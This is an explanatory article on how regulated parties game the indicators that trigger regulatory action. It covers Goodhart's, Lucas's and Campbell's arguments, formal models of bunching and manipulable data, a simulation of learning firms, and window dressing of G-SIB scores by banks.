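# Gaming of indicators that trigger regulatory action

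## What happens to an indicator when a rule depends on it

Gaming a regulatory indicator means improving the number a regulator watches without improving what the regulator cares about. This is possible because regulators often cannot observe what they care about. A banking supervisor worries about the damage a bank would do if it failed, but nobody can measure that damage until the bank fails, so the supervisor collects figures on the bank's size and activities. Once the supervisor starts acting on those figures, the bank has a reason to manage them, and they may become less reliable indicators of the damage.

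Suppose a town council wants residents near noisy bars to be able to sleep. Officials cannot stand outside every bar all night, so an inspector measures the sound level at each bar's front door at 11 p.m. on Fridays, and the council reviews the licence of any bar where the reading is above 70 decibels. The reading is an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for something a regulator cares about but cannot observe directly, in this case residents' lost sleep. The licence rule is a trigger, a rule that prescribes regulatory action when an indicator crosses a stated value, called the threshold, which here is 70 decibels.

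The council may have had good grounds for its choice, such as an earlier survey showing that the bars with high Friday readings also drew the most complaints. But it ran that survey when bar owners had no reason to treat eleven o'clock on a Friday differently from any other time.

### Goodhart's law

The Bank of England ran into the same difficulty with money in the early 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, had helped to estimate how the amount of money people in Britain held was related to their incomes and to interest rates. He recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this stability as one argument for ending the direct controls on bank credit that had been in force more or less continuously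 since 1939. If the relationship held, officials could steer the money supply with interest rates alone.

The new system began in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation for broad money had broken down, though the one for M1 still worked. Bank lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart agrees that policy was much too weak, but attributes a large part of the breakdown to the reform itself. It left banks free to compete for deposits, and they increased broad money by offering such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing their loans back in a bank.

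Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years. Goodhart noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote, now known as Goodhart's law: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In the retrospective *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

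That modesty seems right. Britain did not publish formal monetary targets until 1976, so the British evidence concerned a number that officials relied on but had not publicly promised to hit. There is also a selection problem, because central banks tended to choose the measure whose past relationship with incomes had looked most stable, and some of that stability was probably luck. Even if nobody changed their behaviour, that luck would run out and the chosen measure would become more like the others, though not obviously the worst of them. A decade later, Andersen's work on a range of developed economies again found that the targeted measure behaved differently from the untargeted ones in each country, as summarised in the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*.

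Goodhart's law applies even when the original correlation is genuine. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales predict births a year or so later because many couples buy rings, marry and have children in that order. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples would marry without rings, or skip the wedding, and have children anyway.

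### The Lucas critique

Goodhart offered little explanation for the pattern he described. The American economist Robert Lucas published one in 1976, while criticising a different practice. Economists of the time fitted equations to past data and then used them to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that such equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

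The main example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's model each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, the seller cannot tell at once whether customers want more of the product or whether all prices are going up. It therefore produces more only to the extent that prices have risen by more than it expected. Adding up across all the sellers gives

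output = trend output + *b* × (inflation − expected inflation)

where *b* measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, so that everyone expects 2 per cent. In a year when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output comes out 1 per cent above trend. A statistician with twenty years of such data would find a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. Now the government decides to exploit it and holds inflation at 4 per cent permanently. Sellers come to expect 4 per cent, the term in brackets falls to zero, and output goes back to trend. The statistician had described the old data correctly. The description was no use for predicting the new policy, because it held only while people expected the old one.

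Lucas saw some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a policy change if the government announces a rule and people understand it. The forecast would rely on data about how behaviour had varied with past policies. If the government instead changes course through a string of unexplained decisions, people work out the new policy slowly and nobody can predict their reactions. Steele calls this hope of forecasting a lifeline, and for that reason reads Goodhart as more pessimistic than Lucas. A published regulatory trigger is an announced rule, so on Lucas's reasoning, firms' responses to a new trigger should be at least partly predictable, provided that someone has studied how firms responded to earlier ones.

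### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, came to a darker view in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the law in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and remark that it arguably has scholarly precedence over Goodhart's.

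Pressure to raise police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, can distort both the statistic and the administration of justice. A force could fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until it had solved the crime. The authorities could offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a list of unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may never have committed. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell's explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, and Campbell described most of it as anecdotal.

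People often use the three names interchangeably, and Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the meaning of each has stretched well beyond the original. The original claims are worth distinguishing. Goodhart claims that the regularity fails: after the council brings in its rule, Friday readings no longer predict which bars keep people awake. Lucas explains that this happens because people re-optimise, so each owner works out again what volume to play, and when, now that a licence depends on the reading. Campbell claims that the measured activity itself suffers. An owner who saves the loudest band for half past eleven makes the reading less informative and the night worse for the neighbours.

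The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of audit in British universities. She was building on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Universities still provide examples. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics managing their publication portfolios and optimising their teaching indicators, in some cases simply to survive in a demanding system.

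### Real and cosmetic responses

Strathern's sentence is too sweeping for judging a regulation, because some people respond to a target as the regulator hoped. If a bar owner soundproofs the walls, the noise reading falls and the neighbours sleep better. This is a real response, meaning that it lowers the underlying risk and therefore the indicator. A cosmetic response lowers the indicator but leaves the risk about the same. There are five main ways to produce a cosmetic response.

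- The owner can shift the timing, turning the music down at five to eleven and up again at a quarter past, much as banks engage in window dressing around their reporting dates.
- Reclassifying items also works, if the council exempts private functions and the owner starts calling Friday night a private function.
- An owner with two entrances can select what the inspector measures by registering the one on the quiet side as the front door.
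- If the council lets bars submit their own readings, the owner can misreport, writing down 68 when the meter showed 75.
- The bar owners' association can influence the definition, for instance by persuading the council to average the reading over the whole evening, including the empty hours after opening.

Only the fourth of these has to involve a lie. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska reserve the word "gaming" for conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it. They say gaming differs from fabrication as tax avoidance differs from tax evasion. Their classic illustration is a 1950s Soviet cartoon in which a factory meets a production target set in tons by making a single gigantic nail, which is real and breaks no rule. Their own research, which draws on official documents and more than a hundred interviews, concerns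 reclassification in British public spending, where officials have reasons to put an item into whichever category looks best. They quote an old Treasury joke that a big enough change of classification can deal with any fiscal crisis. They also cite hospitals that blurred the line between admitting an emergency patient and starting treatment to meet waiting-time targets.

Regulators may go along with a cosmetic response. Goodhart points out in his retrospective that authorities who have set a target want to show that people are meeting it, so they may ignore manipulation they notice and then claim success. Lucas's argument concerns how the public reacts to a policy and doesn't cover this motive.

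All this makes a falling indicator hard to read. Hood and Piotrowska explain the problem by separating the true value of a quantity from the value that people report. In symbols,

reported change = true change + change in the reporting gap

where the reporting gap is the reported value minus the true one. While nobody gains by shading the figures, the gap is likely to be small and the reported change is a fair guide to the true one. A rule that rewards low figures gives people a reason to widen the gap, and the regulator sees only the sum. If the average Friday reading in the town drops from 74 decibels to 68, the streets may be six decibels quieter, or they may be six decibels quieter for twenty minutes a week. The first would be good news. The second could leave residents worse off than if the council had never made the rule, since a council that believes its own figures may cut back its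 night patrols. An indicator that carried consequences from its first day is harder still to interpret, because no clean figures exist from before the incentive began.

An indicator can misstate the underlying risk even when no one has gamed it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who sees only an imperfect proxy for a goal and accepts every case in which the proxy clears a threshold. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the best scores will tend to have had favourable errors, and their true quality will on average be lower than their scores suggest. So a finding that firms that meet a threshold are riskier than their figures imply does not by itself establish gaming. A researcher also has to show that the figures changed when the incentive did, or that they differ from the truth in a way that chance would not produce.

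The same question now arises for human oversight of AI. The candidate indicators measure how far people check, correct or decide what an AI system does. One example is the share of the system's decisions that a person reviews. No regulator is yet known to act automatically when such an indicator crosses a numerical threshold, so nobody has been able to observe how firms respond to such a rule. Figures that companies produce while nothing depends on them are a poor guide to what would happen under one, for the reason Lucas gave. The evidence has to come from banking and other fields where firms have already been subject to triggers.

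## What formal models and simulations predict

When a rule triggers action at a stated threshold, firms just beyond the threshold have the strongest incentive to change their readings. They can escape the whole consequence with a small change, while firms far beyond the threshold would need a large and much more expensive one. With a few assumptions about costs, a model can predict which firms will manage their readings, by how much, and how useful the readings will then be to the regulator.

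### A penalty at a single threshold

Suppose a regulator publishes a risk index and charges a penalty, *F*, to any firm whose reading is above a threshold, *T*. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, because the firm's cost jumps there instead of rising gradually. Each firm has a natural reading, the one it would report if nothing depended on it. A firm whose natural reading lies *m* points above *T* can report honestly and pay *F*. Or it can bring the reading down to *T* by cosmetic means, at a cost of

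*cm*²/2

where *c* measures how hard the indicator is to manage. Squaring *m* makes each further point more expensive than the last, which seems reasonable, since a firm will use its easiest tricks first. The firm manages its reading if that costs no more than the penalty. Setting *cm*²/2 ≤ *F* and rearranging gives

*m* ≤ √(2*F*/*c*)

If the threshold is 100, the penalty is 8 and *c* is 1, the right-hand side is √16, or 4. Every firm with a natural reading between 100 and 104 therefore reports exactly 100. A firm at 103 spends 4.5 to avoid the penalty of 8. A firm at 105 would have to spend 12.5, so it reports 105 and pays the penalty.

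Suppose there are ten firms for every point on the index, evenly spaced. Before the rule, ten firms had readings between 99 and 100, with an average of 99.5. After the rule, that range holds 50 firms, the original ten plus 40 that have come down from between 100 and 104, where no firms remain. The newcomers have a natural average of 102, so the natural average of all 50 is 101.5. This pattern, with too many firms just on the favourable side of a threshold and too few just beyond it, is called bunching, and economists have looked for it in real data.

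The example illustrates the Lucas critique. A regulator who studied the index before the rule would have correctly found that firms reading between 99 and 100 had an average risk of 99.5. Under the rule, that estimate is two points too low, even though the old data were accurate. Readings below 99 and above 104 still mean what they did before, but the regulator presumably set the threshold at 100 because it most wanted to distinguish between firms near that level.

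This assumes that the 40 firms made cosmetic changes. Suppose they had instead reduced their actual risk to 100, at the same cost. The regulator would see identical readings, with 50 firms between 99 and 100 and none between 100 and 104, but the average risk of the 50 would be 99.9 and the rule would have worked. Bunching in published figures can therefore show that firms responded to a threshold, but not whether they became safer.

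Because of the square root in the formula, quadrupling the penalty to 32 only doubles the range of firms that manage their readings, from four points to eight. At the original penalty, quadrupling *c*, perhaps by checking readings more closely, halves the range from four points to two.

### Splitting one large step into five small ones

One remedy is to replace the single jump with several smaller ones, as bank regulators have considered doing for the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. In the range from 100 to 120, for example, the regulator could replace the penalty of 8 at 100 with a penalty of 1.6 at each of 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116. A firm near the top of the range would still pay 8 in total, but the largest reduction in its indicator that any firm finds worthwhile would fall from 4 points to √3.2, or about 1.8.

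The average reduction across all firms is the same with the wide band as with the narrow ones. In a band of width *W*, the share of firms that manage is √(2*F*/*c*) divided by *W*. Their reductions are spread evenly from zero to √(2*F*/*c*), so they average half of that maximum. Multiplying the share by this average gives *F*/(*cW*) across all firms in the band, which is 8/20 for the wide band and 1.6/4 for each narrow one, or 0.4 in both cases.

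| | One band of 20 points | Five bands of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty at each threshold | 8 | 1.6 |
| Largest reduction in a reading | 4 | 1.8 |
| Share of firms that manage | 20% | 45% |
| Average reduction, all firms | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average spending on management, all firms | 0.53 | 0.24 |

More than twice as many firms manage their readings under the narrow bands, but each does less of it, and the firms waste less than half as much money. The narrow bands help a regulator who fears that a very risky firm will pass for a moderately risky one, but they don't help a statistician who wants to know the industry average.

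This is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes quadratic costs, evenly spread firms and no fixed cost of managing readings. Changing the cost assumptions mostly strengthens the case for splitting. If every point of reduction cost the same, say 2, splitting would cut the average reduction from 0.4 to 0.08. If setting up a scheme to manage readings cost more than 1.6, no firm would do so at the small thresholds, though some still would at the large one. An uneven spread of firms can weaken the case for splitting. If every firm in an industry had a natural reading between 108 and 109, none would manage its reading with one threshold at 100, since coming down at least eight points would cost at least 32. With five thresholds, all of them would come down to 108.

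### Firms that differ in their ability to game

The regulator could keep dividing the penalty into smaller steps until it rises smoothly, by 0.4 for each point on the index. Every firm more than a fraction of a point above 100 would then lower its reading by the same 0.4 points, because any further reduction would cost more than it saved. A regulator who knew this could add 0.4 to each of these firms' readings to recover the true values. The firms would waste some money, but the index would still rank them correctly.

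That correction fails if some firms can manage the index more easily than others. A firm with *c* equal to 1 lowers its reading by 0.4, but a firm with *c* equal to 0.1 lowers it by 4. A regulator that sees a reading of 110 can't tell whether the firm's natural level is 110.4 or 114.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a general model of this problem. People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. An observer sees one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise or the number becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

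The paper also shows that giving the number to more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. A supervisor's risk index might work well while only the supervisor uses it. If lenders and investors begin to rely on it too, firms benefit more from a good reading and put more effort into getting one, so the index may become less informative even if the supervisor changes nothing.

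### Giving manipulable data less weight

The same two economists then asked what a decision-maker should do about it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider someone who must match a decision to each person's natural level, as a lender matches a credit limit to a borrower's reliability. The lender chooses a weight, β, that determines how strongly the decision depends on the reading. People respond to the weight, so that, in the simplest version,

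reading = natural level + β × gaming ability

Here people want high readings, as with a credit score. Suppose one borrower has a natural score of 650 and a gaming ability of 50, and another has a natural score of 690 and a gaming ability of 10. If β, the weight the lender gives the score, is 1, both reach 700 and the lender cannot tell them apart. If β is 0.5, they reach 675 and 695, so the lender learns more by relying on the score less.

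Lowering the weight to zero would be useless, because the lender would see perfectly honest scores and ignore them. The best weight lies somewhere in between. Frankel and Kartik measure the lender's loss as the average squared gap between the decision and the natural level, and divide it into two parts. One part comes from the information that gaming has destroyed, and the other from the lender's poor use of the information that remains.

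In the paper's worked example, natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. A naive lender estimates the weight from old data, in which nobody was gaming, and gets 1. Once borrowers respond to that weight, new data give an estimate of 0.5. If the lender adopts 0.5, borrowers game less and the next estimate is 0.8. The one after that is about 0.61, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68. This is a fixed point, where the lender's rule is the best response to the data it produces, but the lender would do better with 0.59, the best weight. The table applies the paper's loss formula to each of these weights.

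| Weight on the reading | Loss from destroyed information | Loss from poor use of it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the reading) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best rule) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (estimate from clean data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the fixed point, the lender is already making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens that use, while the reduction in gaming brings an immediate gain. The best weight in the model is therefore always below the fixed point. The last row shows that a rule based on clean historical data, applied as if nobody would react, does no better in this example than ignoring the indicator. Most of the improvement comes from noticing this and estimating again. Lowering the weight further, to 0.59, adds a modest amount here but far more for some other parameter values.

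The best rule is hard to stick to. Once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are fairly reliable, and the lender would then do better with a weight of 0.74. If borrowers expect the lender to raise the weight, they will game their scores as if it already had. A lender in a competitive market can hardly avoid raising it, since its rivals will use any information it ignores. A regulator that has written the weight into a published rule can hold to it more easily, and a supervisor with wide discretion probably falls somewhere in between. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, suggests another way to constrain the decision-maker. An intermediary combines several measurements into a single coarser score and shows the decision-maker only that score. Withholding detail can improve predictions because the decision-maker cannot overreact to figures it never receives.

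Frankel and Kartik describe two limits to their advice. They treat all manipulation as pure gaming, but if the effort is valuable in itself, as with a real response to a safety rule, a decision-maker may want to put more weight on the indicator to encourage it. The advice can also reverse if the decision-maker wants to identify gaming ability. In a version of the model where the two traits are unrelated and the manipulability parameter is 1, as in the worked example, the best rule puts more weight on the indicator than the fixed point does once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the decision-maker is trying to match.

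*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students paid for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted students' college outcomes better, possibly because whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at university. A similar benefit is hard to think of in bank supervision, where skill at lowering an indicator is no obvious sign that a bank would do less damage if it failed. But the Brazilian result shows that higher stakes need not make an indicator worse, so the direction of the effect has to be measured in each case.

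### Credit scores after borrowers respond

A model of lending by Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, follows Goodhart's original argument more closely. A lender has data on past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate anything, and uses them to estimate

probability of repayment = *a* + *b* × *x*

where *x* is some financial measure, such as the ratio of a firm's assets to its debts. The lender publishes the equation and sets interest rates by it. New borrowers can report a higher *x* than the true one, at a cost. In one version of the model that cost is *cm*²/2, as in the notch example. In the other, each borrower simply decides whether to inflate *x* by a fixed amount. The lender then estimates the equation again using the new borrowers' reports and repayments.

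If *b* was above zero, at least one of *a* and *b* must be lower in the new estimates than in the old. If *b* was zero, the estimates stay the same, because a measure that never predicted repayment has no effect on anyone's interest rate and nobody has a reason to manipulate it. The paper therefore describes its result as a qualified version of Goodhart's law, in which only relationships that were useful for prediction break down. The result also holds for logit and probit, two standard S-shaped curves for estimating probabilities.

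Weak borrowers manipulate the most in this model because they have the most to gain. In the paper's numerical examples, the risk-free interest rate is zero and lenders recover half of a loan that defaults. For a borrower with an estimated 50 per cent chance of repaying, the lender breaks even at an interest rate of 50 per cent. Raising the estimate to 55 per cent lowers the rate by nine percentage points, to about 41 per cent. For a borrower at 90 per cent, the same five-point improvement lowers the rate by about three percentage points.

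Because weak borrowers inflate *x* by more than strong ones, the reported values lie closer together than the true ones, and a one-point difference in reported values corresponds to a larger true difference. In the simulations with quadratic costs, the new estimate of *b* was higher than the original, while *a* fell to offset the general inflation. A regulator who checked for gaming by looking for a weaker link between the indicator and risk would have found a steeper one and might have felt reassured.

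The model also supports the earlier point that differences in gaming do more harm than gaming itself. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and every borrower inflates *x* by 0.2. Every predicted probability is then 0.05 too high, and the lender can correct this by lowering *a* to 0.45. In the version with a fixed amount of inflation, Gamba and Hennessy find that when *b* is large enough, the lender predicts best by publishing a steeper equation than the true one, because everybody then manipulates *x* and the lender can correct for it. With quadratic costs, a lender that can commit to a rule chooses almost the same equation as one that cannot.

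Neither finding fits neatly with the advice to give manipulable data less weight. Whether a regulator should rely on an indicator less, more or about the same depends on how much it costs to manipulate, which regulators rarely know. Encouraging everyone to game the indicator would be a strange policy in any case. The lender in this model cares only about accurate predictions, so the model doesn't count the money borrowers spend on manipulation as a drawback.

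The models differ even more on the size of the problem. In the linear examples, once the lender had re-estimated the equation, manipulation raised the average squared prediction error by no more than about 0.00004. At the other extreme, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates an ordinary regression that predicts an outcome from three kinds of behaviour and is not re-estimated. Its average squared error was 0.266 with honest data and 3,961 when the simulated people manipulated their behaviour in response to it.

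The regression's weights were close to the true ones, and even the exact true weights gave an error of 3,745, so more data about the old behaviour would not have helped. Both extremes follow from numbers the researchers picked, and neither is an estimate of how much a real regulator would lose.

### A simulated market of firms that learn

The models so far assume that firms already know the best way to respond. In practice, firms learn by trial and error, copy each other and face regulators who revise the rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates a market with all of these features to examine what happens when regulators publish rules in a form that computers can read and test. Publishing rules this way makes compliance easier to check, but it also makes the exact threshold easier to find.

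Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. Each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies. The most cautious is doing more than the rule requires, which is expensive (a cost of 0.21) and causes little harm to consumers (0.03). The cheapest is open non-compliance, with a cost of 0.018 and harm of 0.265. Strategies such as barely complying or shifting into a loophole fall in between. Firms choose by Q-learning, a simple method in which each firm keeps a running score of how well each strategy has worked in each situation. They also imitate profitable competitors.

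The model separates a firm's actual conduct from the signal that the regulator sees. Clearer rules make the signal less noisy, which makes more firms appear near the threshold even if none has changed its conduct. An earlier version of the simulation could produce apparent clustering this way, so He rebuilt it. In the final version, conduct counts as clustered when it falls within 0.045 of the threshold on the legal side. The threshold starts at 0.58.

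He compared five regimes, running each 30 times with different random numbers and averaging over the last 30 per cent of each run. Two have fixed rules, one vague and one machine-readable. In the third, the regulator adjusts the threshold and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises. In the fourth, the regulator uses Q-learning to decide when to tighten, relax or audit. In the fifth, the regulator also updates the rules, but counters gaming by randomising the margin used for audits and by intervening when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm looks bad, whatever the firm's reading. The expected number of audits is the same as the audit budget would allow without these measures, so any improvement doesn't come from auditing more.

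| Regime | Share of firms with conduct near the line | Share with signal near the line | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, ordinary updating | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

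In He's model, making the rules machine-readable raised the clustering of conduct from 0.367 to 0.411 and harm from 0.175 to 0.202. The signal changed much more than the conduct, so a regulator looking only at its own data would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour. When He made the signal more precise but kept everything else at the vague-rule setting, conduct clustering rose only to 0.376. The rest of the increase depended on other effects of machine-readable rules in the model, such as letting firms adjust faster and copy one another more often.

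Ordinary updating of the threshold reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on clustering, because many firms settled near the new threshold after each revision. The learning regulator did better on both but changed the rules far more often. The study's author suspects that the regulator's training was too short and that its objective gave too little weight to stability.

The anti-gaming design cut clustering by 0.032 and harm by 0.025 compared with fixed machine-readable rules. To find out why, He removed its parts one at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the outcome check, but only to 0.179 without the random margins. With both removed and the audit probability raised from 0.12 to 0.16, harm was 0.196. In this model, the outcome check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm, and extra audits did little to replace it. Random margins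 had a smaller effect on clustering, and He recommends using chance only to choose whom to inspect, so that the legal standard stays public. Keeping part of the test secret would be a more drastic way to make the threshold hard to find.

Gaming remained common even under the best design. The share of firms using strategies at or over the edge fell only from 0.868 to 0.802, and the use of loopholes rose slightly, from 0.114 to 0.126. Vague fixed rules had the lowest harm and the least clustering of all five regimes, so the anti-gaming design roughly undid the harm and clustering that clear, machine-readable rules had added. That isn't a good argument for vague rules in practice, because the simulation leaves out courts and legal advice, and much of the burden of an unclear rule falls on firms that want to comply.

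Machine-readable rules still increased clustering when he raised the penalties and when he varied the width of the band that counted as "near the line" from 0.025 to 0.080. The anti-gaming design's effect on clustering disappeared at the widest setting, where the band also includes firms that comply with some room to spare.

The simulation cannot establish how real firms behave. The costs and harms of its seven strategies were chosen to make the mechanism visible, not estimated from any industry. Strategies near the line cost less and do more harm because the model is built that way, and imitation increases with machine-readability for the same reason. The paper's very small *p*-values show that the differences are unlikely to come from random variation between runs, but they don't test whether the assumptions are right. The simulation does show that clustering and harm can rise together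 without anyone intending it, when firms merely repeat what has worked before.

The success of the outcome check needs particular caution because the check works only if the regulator can observe the harm itself reasonably well, even if late and with errors. Consumer complaints might reveal the harm from a faulty product, but a bank supervisor has no equivalent before a bank fails. For further work, He suggests calibrating the model to a particular field of regulation and examining whether firms move closer to real thresholds once regulators have put them into code.

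## How banks shrink their balance sheets before reporting dates

Window dressing means temporarily changing a balance sheet around the date on which somebody measures it. American regulators and newspaper columnists accused banks of it soon after the Civil War, as Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) recount in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*

Bank data are unusually useful for studying this kind of gaming because supervisors often collect the same figure several times a year but attach consequences to it on only one date. Researchers can compare the figure on that date with the figures from the rest of the year. A bank that has really become less risky should still be smaller in the spring, so one that shrinks in December and has grown back by March made only a cosmetic change.

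### How a bank gets its score

Much of the recent research concerns global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, which must hold extra capital because their failure would harm the financial system. Capital is funding from shareholders, including retained profits, that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, gives each of the world's largest banks a G-SIB score once a year. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) describes how the score is calculated.

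Banks with total exposures above €200 billion report their activity on 13 indicators. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 large banks, which gives the bank's market share. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ sample total)

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. A bank with 2 per cent of every activity would score 200.

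| Category (20% each) | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to them (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms (6.67%), liabilities to them (6.67%), securities outstanding (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody (6.67%), payments* (6.67%), underwriting* (3.33%), trading volume* (3.33%) |
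| Complexity | Notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%), hard-to-value "Level 3" assets (6.67%), trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67%) |

The three indicators with an asterisk add up activity over the whole year. The other ten, which carry nearly 87 per cent of the weight, measure the bank's position on the last day of its financial year.

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB and must hold a capital surcharge, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, each scaled by its riskiness). The surcharge is 1 per cent for scores from 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point in each of the next three 100-point bands. At 530 it jumps from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. Supervisors can use their judgement to move a bank into a higher band or, under stricter conditions, a lower one. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026)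 reported in November 2026 that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2 per cent and MUFG's would fall to 1 per cent.

### A bank near the edge of a band

A hypothetical bank would score 233 on an ordinary day, just above the threshold of 230. It has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its derivatives have a notional amount of €25 trillion. The notional amount is the face value used to calculate the payments. An interest-rate swap on €1 billion counts as €1 billion, even if the parties only ever exchange a few million in interest.

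If the sample total for derivatives is €632 trillion, the global total in mid-2022, the bank's share is about 396 basis points, which adds 26.4 points to its score after weighting. Suppose the bank cuts its derivatives by a fifth just before the end of December and rebuilds them in January.

| | Early December | 31 December | Late January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's derivatives (€ trillion) | 25 | 20 | 25 |
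| Sample total (€ trillion) | 632 | 627 | 632 |
| Points from derivatives | 26.4 | 21.3 | 26.4 |
| Points from everything else | 206.6 | 206.6 | 206.6 |
| Score | 233.0 | 227.9 | 233.0 |
| Surcharge at that score | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Capital needed (€ billion) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The Committee sees only the middle column, so the bank saves €2.5 billion of capital for at least a year. A bank with a score of 280 would save nothing by making the same cut.

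Banks can also shrink their balance sheets by cutting back on repo. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. Most repos last a single business day, so a bank can stop renewing them shortly before the reporting date. Repo counts towards several indicators, though it isn't one itself. A single repo loan from a foreign bank may add to a bank's total exposures, its liabilities to financial firms and its cross-border liabilities.

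### December scores against the rest of the year

Garcia and colleagues estimated what the scores of EU banks would have been on other dates. They used quarterly supervisory records for 166 banks from the end of 2014 to March 2020, and these records closely matched the ten year-end indicators. The Committee publishes the sample totals only once a year, so the economists assumed that each total moved in a straight line from one December to the next.

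They found that up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year if the Committee had used the September or March figures. Ten were in a lower band than they would otherwise have been, and the other three avoided G-SIB status. Together, the 13 banks saved about €31 billion in capital a year, or 0.6 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

The bank-by-bank results are more convincing for some cases than others. Six banks dropped into a lower band at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were back above the threshold each March, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But only one of the three banks that escaped designation ever had a score that fell and rebounded this way. The other two scored higher on only one side of the year-end, so they may simply have been growing or shrinking.

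The estimated scores also contain some error. The ratio of Garcia and colleagues' December estimates to the official scores typically varied by about 7 per cent from year to year for a G-SIB. At a score of 230 that is 16 points, the same as the average fall they estimated between September and December. Using estimated scores for all three dates, which is a fairer comparison, reduces the count from 13 banks to nine. When they also assumed that window dressing by banks everywhere cut sample totals by 15 per cent every December, five banks remained, one of which had escaped designation. I would therefore treat 13 as the top of a range.

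In a regression on the same data, the average year-end fall was about 5 points for all banks, with a further 4 for banks large enough to report to the Committee and a further 12 for G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs fell by more than 70 points, most of the width of a band. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues had raised the question earlier, in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018). Their follow-up work, which covered about half as many banks, estimated the extra fall for G-SIBs at 8 points.

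Relative to other banks, G-SIBs cut loans to and deposits from other financial firms most, followed by derivatives. They cut Level 3 assets, which are hard to value and slow to sell, no more than other banks did. G-SIBs that were short of capital cut more than the rest. Those in the bottom quarter of the sample on one measure of capital strength lowered their scores by an extra 22 to 27 points, and those in the bottom quarter on two measures by about 37, though these estimates are based on few banks.

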